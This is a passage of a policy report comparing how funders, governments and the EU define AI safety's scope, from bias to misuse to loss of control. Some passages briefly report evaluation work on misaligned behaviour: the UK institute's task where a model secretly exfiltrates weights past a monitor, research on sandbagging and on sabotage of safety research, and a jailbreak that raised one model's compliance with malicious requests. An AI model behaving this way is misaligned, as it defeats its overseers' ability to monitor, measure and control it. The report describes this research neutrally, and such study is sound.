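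They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased and toxic text out of training data might do little about existential risk. Their examples are good evidence that politicians have not forgotten present harms, but can't show how much more politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the seven authors also worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

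Newsom's veto slightly supports the opposite complaint, because one of his objections was that the bill overlooked the risks of smaller, specialized models. But he also said that it could burden the state's AI companies, and that alone may have been enough for him to veto it.

### What specialists would fund

Specialists have more direct influence over research grants than the public does. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 (10.3%) rated at least one area. Roughly half of those who described their jobs were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits.

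The researchers rated only areas they knew, scoring each from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score of up to 25. The table gives the top five areas and three others relevant to the boundary between misuse and alignment.

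| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
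| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| Mitigating harmful outputs | Too few ratings | Too few ratings | Not ranked |

Raters gave almost equal scores to research that tests for catastrophic misuse and research that tests for misalignment. They gave a lower score to research on getting models to reveal what they know, a long-standing problem in alignment, mainly because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

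The exact order means little. Only three people rated the weapons tests, and if one of them had marked their importance one point lower, the area's score would have dropped to 18.78 and its rank from second to fifth. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

The survey does not show how specialists rank content moderation, because all 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, including the mitigation of harmful outputs, received too few ratings to be ranked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the many machine learning academics among the respondents may have favoured topics popular in their own field. The division between the research communities would also have reduced the number of ratings for these areas if it led ethics researchers to ignore a survey on "reliability and security". A higher response rate might not have helped these areas much, because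 offensive answers rarely cause 100 deaths.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, written by a larger group led by Casper and Mindermann, lists both the rapid growth in misuse and models that resist oversight among its most urgent priorities, but its contributors did not have to choose between them.

### Today's factions

Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described three groups: people worried about far-future risks, people alarmed by the practical problems of chatbots and deepfakes, and people motivated by revenue or national security. Alliances have since become more complicated. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* notes that Steve Bannon, the populist former Trump adviser, and Elizabeth Warren, a progressive senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Justen works for a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, and discloses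 that this funder is a major player in the story.

The groups below overlap, and some of their members would object to the company.

| Group | Main concern | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners on extinction | Humans losing control of AI | ControlAI, Pause AI, Future of Life Institute |
| Critics of present harms | Bias, misinformation, loss of privacy | Gebru, Bender, Mitchell |
| Populists | The power of technology companies | Bannon, opponents of data centres |
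| Family and child-safety groups | Harm to children | Parents RISE!, National Center on Sexual Exploitation |
| Company leaders who want more testing | Dangerous frontier models | Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei |
| Advocates of fast or open development | Losing AI's benefits or America's lead | Jensen Huang, Marc Andreessen, David Sacks |

The company leaders set out their positions within two weeks of one another in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, that would test models before release. Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that open models give defenders more tools. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips.

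The populists' views fit poorly into a contest between concern about present harms and concern about extinction. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes their fear of "technofeudalism", Bannon's word for rule by wealthy technology interests, and contrasts them with optimists such as Sacks and Andreessen. In an interview that Qureshi recorded in June 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun describes similar anger in protests and votes against data centres. Someone who mainly distrusts the technology companies can support laws on both deepfakes and superintelligence for that same reason.

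### Campaigns that join child safety to catastrophic risk

Several campaigns have brought these groups together. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, lists the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers and Parents RISE! among its supporters, alongside ControlAI, Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute. In October, a youth-led AI safety group announced four main goals: to prevent catastrophic risk, let states pass their own laws, protect people from digital fakes, and have companies design products that help and protect their users (Gold, 2026, *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*).

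In 2024, Aguirre told people worried about deepfakes to talk about deepfakes. He is now a co-founder of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". This is compatible with his earlier advice, since allies can campaign together and still call their problems by different names.

Some campaigners on catastrophic risk think they need the wider appeal. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger with their own lives. When they tested campaign messages, they found more concern when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which supports the declaration. *Extinction risk is not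 the right first sentence*, an essay by an ally, cites a Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners were talking about extinction more.

Much else happened in AI in those two years, so the fall doesn't prove that the warnings backfired. A message about mental health that raises concern about AI may build support for a law on chatbots but not for one on superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi found some spillover from headlines about existential risk to concern about immediate harms, but campaigners who start with child safety need concern to spread from immediate harms to existential risk.

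Child safety also changes the politics of content moderation. In 2024, opponents of a broad definition of AI safety worried that conservatives would dismiss all AI safety work as "woke AI". Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports that the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and others have formed a coalition that plans to spend at least $10 million on its campaign in 2026. Conservatives who object to filters for hate speech may welcome filters that keep sexual material from children, so the political risk of including content moderation in AI safety depends on which content is filtered.

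AI companies can campaign on child safety too. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents, proposed a California ballot measure that would require parental controls, independent audits, and safeguards against content that promotes self-harm or eating disorders. In March 2026, the privacy group EPIC joined child-safety advocates and technology policy organizations in asking OpenAI to withdraw it (EPIC, 2026). They said the measure's protections were too narrow, and that it would limit families' ability to sue and let companies write the rules for harms they had caused. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations that they linked to ChatGPT.

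## How governments redrew what their AI institutes cover

When the British government narrowed the work of its AI institute, it kept child safety within the institute's scope. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the new scope in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The institute would study serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

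This distinction divides the harms that content moderation covers. A developer can train a model not to write either scam emails or racist jokes, but Kyle included the first and apparently excluded the second. He seems to have sorted harms by whether they are crimes. Fraud and child abuse images are crimes in Britain, so an institute can study them without having to decide what people may say. But stirring up racial hatred is also a crime in Britain, and Kyle didn't explain whether the institute would cover it.

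Kyle also kept misalignment in scope. He cited a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The new name therefore doesn't follow the academic distinction between safety and security, which depends on whether anyone intends harm. The institute's scope also doesn't match the broad sense of AI safety, which would include bias, or the narrow sense, which would leave out most fraud.

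### Whether the British institute had ever worked on bias

The government presented the new scope as a continuation of the institute's existing work. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". His written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), describes the new scope as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". A technology department spokesperson went further in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), saying that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities".

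The founding documents make that last claim hard to accept. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised research on all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The technology department's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the likely subjects of early tests, and proposed tools to check training data for bias. When a committee of MPs asked Matt Clifford, who helped organize the first AI Safety Summit, whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, he said it was, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

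A plan to test doesn't show that much testing was done, but the institute had at least invited grant applications on societal harms, as Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Bias had been part of its official remit, even if its staff spent most of their time on other things.

The table compares the founding paper's test priorities with Kyle's letter and *Our Research Agenda*, which the institute published under its new name, the AI Security Institute.

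| Harm | Test priorities, 2023 | Kyle's letter, 2025 | Later research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Included | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of control over AI | Included | Included, as a future risk | Included |
| Fraud and other crime | Cybercrime | Included, with a new team | Included |
| Child sexual abuse images | Not named | Included | Being explored |
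| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Not named | Included |
| Psychological harm | Included | Not named | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | No area of its own |

### The objections and the government's answer

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the scope of its own AI institute. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with them.

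Kyle said that his department handled bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that an AI system does what its supplier claims. This partly answers the objection. The best-known Dutch scandal involved a system that scored families for the risk of benefit fraud. An institute that tests the most advanced AI models would probably never have examined it, so a programme aimed at ordinary uses of AI is better suited to that kind of problem.

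That answer is weaker for bias in the advanced models themselves. The institute gets to test many of them before release, which neither programme Kyle named does, at least by his description. If a new chatbot gave worse medical advice to women than to men, the government team best placed to find out early would no longer be checking for it.

The AI Now Institute, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, was worried instead about how the government might use AI. It took the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of advanced AI, and argued that the models' vulnerability to cyberattack could itself threaten national security. Restoring research on bias to the UK institute's remit would not address this concern.

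Critics also disagreed about the motive. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the change as part of a British turn towards American priorities, and notes that both countries had refused to sign a statement on AI at a summit in Paris that February. Meyer drew a similar link at the time. The timing is consistent with this, although Britain wasn't copying the American name, since it renamed its institute almost four months before the United States did. Kyle justified the change as matching what the public expected of such a body.

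### What the British institute did afterwards

The clearest addition was a team that works with the Home Office on criminal misuse. By July 2025 the institute was advertising for someone to lead this work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

One of the institute's tests resembles what a company's trust and safety department might do. The institute and other parts of government wrote questions asking for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money without the auditors noticing. Some questions were plainly harmful, and others could have been asked for an innocent reason. The institute reworded them to make a larger set, gave them to various models, and had a language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. It passes such findings to developers so they can fill gaps in their refusal training.

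The early versions of this test covered only text and gave each model a single message. They also measured only whether the model complied, and a model can comply with a request for help with embezzlement without giving the criminal any information that they couldn't find with a web search. The institute therefore planned studies in which some people would attempt long tasks with a model and others with only internet search.

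Meanwhile, the renamed institute continued to work on misalignment. Its research agenda has a section on autonomous systems, although Meyer had thought the institute no longer seemed to focus on AI "running amok". The institute built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model must secretly send out a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, while completing a legitimate job that another model monitors. The agenda also includes research on sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. The institute also funds outside research on such questions through the Alignment Project.

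Some societal harms came back under other headings. The agenda describes research on "societal resilience" as new for 2025. In *Navigating the uncharted*, the institute says the team doing this work studies emotional dependence on chatbots, excessive reliance on AI for critical decisions, fraud, and instability in financial markets. The institute also mentions chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm. Another team studies how AI can manipulate people. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute published a paper on how a question's phrasing affects a model's tendency to flatter its user, and a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

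The renaming removed bias from the institute's stated scope and added crime, but the institute did not become purely a security body. The technology department, DSIT, still called it the world's leading government capability "dedicated to AI safety and security research" in its annual report for the year to March 2026. By then the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and employed over 100 technical staff. It had been hiring since 2023, before it was renamed, so that growth can't be credited to the new name.

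In July 2026 the government decided to abolish the technology department and move responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*). This complicates Kyle's answer to Birtwistle, because the department that was supposed to handle bias outside the institute was going to be abolished.

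By then the government was talking more about losing control of AI. In October it was considering whether a cybersecurity bill should cover autonomous systems that evade human oversight, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The next month the institute warned in a letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, cited the letter when he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted an international agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times's *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

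### The American institute and "woke AI"

The Biden administration placed its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

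Lutnick gave no example of censorship by the institute, which had no power to tell companies what their models could say. It worked through voluntary agreements, as the new Center does. The Center's tasks include testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign AI systems for backdoors and malign influence, and represents American interests against what the department considers burdensome regulation abroad. Unlike Kyle, Lutnick did not mention the possibility that American models might pursue aims of their own.

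The policy researcher Paulo Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. That fairly describes Lutnick's language, but the tests changed less. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly for skills in biology, hacking and software, and Lutnick's list includes both biology and hacking.

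Signs of a change in the institute's work appeared before its name changed. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement. In it, NIST no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or fairness among the skills it wanted from partners, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The agreement is better evidence of a change in the work than the new name is, though it shows only what the government asked for.

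The same concern led to a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. A model should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it should be politically neutral. Neutrality means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into the model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples is an image generator, evidently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures. A supplier that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

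The order is itself a form of content moderation, though opponents of content moderation generally welcomed it. The government is deciding what a model may produce and enforcing that decision through contracts. The order also puts bias back on the government's agenda, but in a different sense. Birtwistle was concerned about systems that treat groups of people unfairly, whereas Trump was concerned about developers who adjust their models to prevent that. Both could object to the Gemini pictures, but they would disagree about a developer who corrects a model's tendency to describe doctors as men.

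Neutrality is also hard to measure. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance relied largely on suppliers' documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and on a way for users to report answers that break the principles. A company can comply with much of this guidance without changing its model.

In September 2025 the Center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that tested for political content as well as misuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. This second result concerns misinformation, a subject the administration wanted to remove from NIST's general guidance on AI risk.

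By late 2026, American agencies were reviewing new models before release. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that British access returned after 17 days, and that the institute has no legal power to demand it. The Center's 2025 remit gives it the unclassified part of such testing. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the work the Center does or what else the reviews cover.

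### What the European code requires

The European Union drew its line in a code of practice rather than in the name of an institute. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they are doing so. Every company that signs its chapter on safety and security must assess four risks:

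- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code suggests considering discrimination, privacy, mental health, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, among other things. But the company judges whether any of these is a systemic risk for its own model. If it concludes that its chatbot's bias is not systemic, it doesn't have to do any further work on that bias under this chapter.

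An early draft of the code treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the European Commission that making it optional to assess such risks was dangerous and undemocratic. Civil society groups also objected, and Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the code neglected the risk to reliable information.

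Each side could cite the AI Act. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. That favours the shorter list, because a small, less capable model can discriminate as much as a large one. But the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks such models can pose, which favours the protesters. The shorter list is easier to defend as a reading of the definition than as a judgment about which harms are serious.

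Some companies thought even the final code was too demanding. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it went beyond the Act. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### The Grok images and the ban on "nudification" apps

Less than six months later, Grok produced the most prominent example of a harm outside the four required risks. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first limited the feature to paying customers, then said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing.

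None of this needed an especially capable model or a jailbreak. xAI could have assessed the four required risks perfectly and still released the feature. The code's longer list mentioned such images but left xAI to decide whether they mattered enough.

Regulators first responded with laws written for social media. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission followed later that month under the Digital Services Act. The EU then amended the AI Act itself through the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, which added a ban on AI "nudification" apps that also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

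The same amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027. These uses include hiring and credit decisions, where discrimination is one of the main dangers. The amendment gave banks with biased loan models more time but banned nudification apps, partly because rules for high-risk uses are harder to write. Few legitimate businesses need nudification apps, so regulators can ban them outright, but every bank has to decide who gets a loan, so regulators must specify what a fair decision looks like.

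### How the International AI Safety Report sorts the same risks

Governments also have a shared scientific summary to draw on. The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 summit, and the British institute provides its secretariat. The second edition, published in February 2026, divides the risks into three groups:

- Malicious use covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
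- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

In the report, "systemic" refers to what happens when many people use AI, so biological weapons are not a systemic risk, although they are one of the clearest examples under the EU's AI Act.

The first edition, which Kyle cited in his letter, gave bias its own section among the malfunctions. Kyle therefore took the warning about loss of control from a report that treated bias as the same broad type of risk. The second edition has no separate section on bias. It concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capability, for reasons close to those behind the EU's shorter list.

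The table compares the report with the three governments' documents. For the United States, it uses Lutnick's list of tasks, because the Center's later priorities are only partly public.

| Harm | British institute | US Center | EU code | International report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Included | Included | Required | Own section |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included | Required | Own section |
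| Loss of control | Included | Not named | Required | Own section |
| Manipulation | Included | Foreign influence only | Required | Own section |
| Fraud | Included | Not named | Company decides | Under criminal activity |
| Sexual images of children | Included | Not named | Company decides; separate ban | Under criminal activity |
| Bias and discrimination | Excluded | Not named | Company decides | No section of its own |

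All four documents clearly cover weapons and cyberattacks, but none clearly covers bias. A government may still address a harm outside its AI institute when these documents leave it out. American agencies must check the models they buy for political bias under a separate order, and the EU punishes the makers of nudification apps under a different part of its law.

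## What funding records show about priorities

The AI Security Institute also pays outside researchers, but private donors have far more money to give. The donors' grant lists and calls for proposals show which kinds of work they will fund as AI safety.

### How much money there is and who gives it

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders. Manifund, itself a small funder, writes it for people who want to apply for grants, donate or work in grantmaking. The table gives the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026 and the basis of each estimate for the year.

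| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Statement by its staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target in a job advertisement, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit for all its causes |
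| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Expected size of its first round |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million | Mixed |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. But its 2026 share will be 58% if the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million in grants it was finalizing in June.

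Coefficient's own figures are similar to Manifund's but cover different categories of funding. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations). Coefficient expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's $409 million is the sum of two funds in Coefficient's public database, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks.

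The database is also badly out of date. Manifund found $287 million in 2026 grants there, but Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone. The missing grants include Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

The totals in the table also count some money twice. For example, Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that makes small grants of its own. Adding the amounts that recipients announce would double-count more money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research organization's backers, and all three are already on Manifund's list.

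The field depends more heavily on a few donors than the number of funders suggests. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and contributing to Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn supports both of those funds too. But Coefficient has begun to attract other donors, who supplied more than $200 million of its 2025 giving across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

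A small number of people decide where AI safety funding goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. A typical grant there needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The staff's sense of what AI safety includes may therefore influence funding more than any published definition does.

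Some participants in the dispute over scope also help distribute funding. Yudkowsky, who wants separate names for work on extinction and work on loan bias, and Ngo, who would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment, are two of the 15 evaluators at Lightcone Commons. Critch sits on the two-person board of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightcone Commons had not published its first grants by 1 November, so outsiders could not check whether its evaluators' views on scope had affected the grants.

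### Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024 and afterwards

In October 2024 a forum user spent a few hours working out how Open Philanthropy divided its technical grants, and published the results in a post titled *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. The user downloaded the list of grants, kept those filed under risks from advanced AI, removed the ones on policy, and sorted the rest by research area, usually based on their titles.

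The technical grants for 2024 totaled $28 million, of which 68% (about $19 million) went to evaluations and benchmarks. Excluding evaluations, annual funding fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. The user concluded that very few grants were directly aimed at making AI systems aligned, controllable or safe. Evaluations might help people understand very well when dangerous systems emerge without stopping anyone from building them.

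An Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed with most of the analysis but said that the website did not yet show every grant approved in 2024, so that year's total was not comparable with earlier totals. The grantmaker also defended evaluations, arguing that evidence of what a model can do may persuade people to invest in safeguards. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for much of its fieldbuilding from a separate budget, which the analysis had left out. The user had already warned that the classification contained errors.

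The analysis is even less useful for separating misuse research from misalignment research. An evaluation can test whether a model helps with biological weapons or whether it deceives its developers, and a grant titled "benchmark" may not show which. Most of the 68% could therefore have gone to either kind of research.

Another count, in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, found that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its own main funder. The three totals for that year differ by a factor of 14:

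| Who counted | What they counted | Total for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Technical alignment and oversight | About $12 million |
| *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | Technical grants listed by October | $28 million |
| Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million |

Someone could cite the $12 million to argue that alignment was severely underfunded, or the $168 million to argue that it was well funded, though both figures describe the same funder in the same year.

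Low spending doesn't necessarily mean that a funder considers the work unimportant. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, blamed low spending there on a shortage of grantmakers, which arose partly because people with the right technical skills were hard to hire. When the organization looked for opportunities it was missing, it also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

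The sums grew in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months, more than the forum user had found for all its technical grants in 2024. The 2026 grant to Resolution is about 13 times what Transformer counted for alignment and oversight in all of 2024. Coefficient Giving also describes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

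The forum user's worry that alignment was getting very little money is therefore out of date. It is harder to say whether alignment's share has grown, because Coefficient announced these grants as examples and did not break down its total by research area.

### Which risks the funders say they will pay for

Calls for proposals show the boundaries of AI safety funding more clearly than funding totals do. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to found new AI safety organizations, with funding that ranges from $200,000 for developing an idea to more than $200 million for expanding a proven one. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the funder automatically filters out proposals "not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI".

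A plan for a better hate speech filter would probably fail at this stage, but a plan for a better way to build filters might pass if the applicant explained how it would stop people from making weapons. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want safety funders to consider such proposals and complain about this gatekeeping. However, a charity that exists partly to reduce catastrophic risks has a good reason to ask what a project would do about them.

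The table compares the stated scope of six programmes. A programme may still pay for something that its description doesn't mention.

| Programme | Misalignment | Catastrophic misuse | Everyday content harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind | Eligible as a catastrophic risk | Eligible as a catastrophic risk | Filtered out unless directly related to catastrophe |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme | Named, as model safety | Named, for biology and hacking | Partly, through effects on young people |
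| Macroscopic | Not named, but funds work on cooperation between AI systems | Named | Not named |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call | Main subject | Not among its three aims | Not among its three aims |
| The Alignment Project | Sole subject | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Named, as loss of control | Named, for hacking and weapons | Partly, through gradual effects on social behaviour |

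Coefficient Giving's filter does not mention misuse, but in a separate call for work on AI governance, the funder counts deliberate misuse as a catastrophic risk and excludes work that is unlikely to have major relevance to such risks. It therefore sets its scope by the size of the harm, not by whether anyone intended it. The companies' frontier safety frameworks do the same.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has the broadest scope of the large funders. Its "AI resilience" programme aims to prepare society to withstand AI's risks. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but he now considers alignment only one part of the problem. The programme therefore covers much more than what a chatbot is allowed to write. Its four areas are biological threats,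 cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, including effects on human connection, learning and development.

Zaremba's plans for biology include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. These would help against an engineered pandemic whether or not anyone had used AI to start it. The OpenAI Foundation would count a grant for air cleaning as AI resilience. Coefficient Giving records biosecurity separately, and gave it $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Comparing the two funders' spending on "AI" would therefore overstate how much the OpenAI Foundation does about misuse relative to Coefficient.

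The Foundation has no public application process for AI safety work, and Manifund notes that the Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the money will go to model safety and how much to young people.

Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, names misuse most directly. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes the funder's interest in "catastrophic AI misuse by malevolent or fanatical actors" and gives controls on computing power and better information security as examples of remedies. Neither remedy involves training a chatbot to refuse requests. Macroscopic says its budget of up to $100 million a year covers both grants and investments, and both AI and animal welfare, so Manifund's figure for 2026 probably overstates what Macroscopic will give to AI safety.

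Schmidt Sciences took a much narrower approach in a 2026 call, which offered up to $5 million or more per project and closed in May. Its three aims are to understand and predict misalignment; to develop measurements and remedies that hold up in new situations; and to find ways of overseeing systems that surpass their human supervisors or interact with one another. The funder wants remedies that control what AI systems learn, "not just what they say".

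The accompanying research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, explains this preference. It argues that existing training methods often change a model's surface behaviour in ways that fail in unfamiliar or adversarial situations. It also calls for research into the causes of emergent misalignment. A study of refusal training might therefore qualify if it tested whether, and how much, the training changes a model's behaviour elsewhere, but a proposal only to make a chatbot refuse more reliably would fit poorly.

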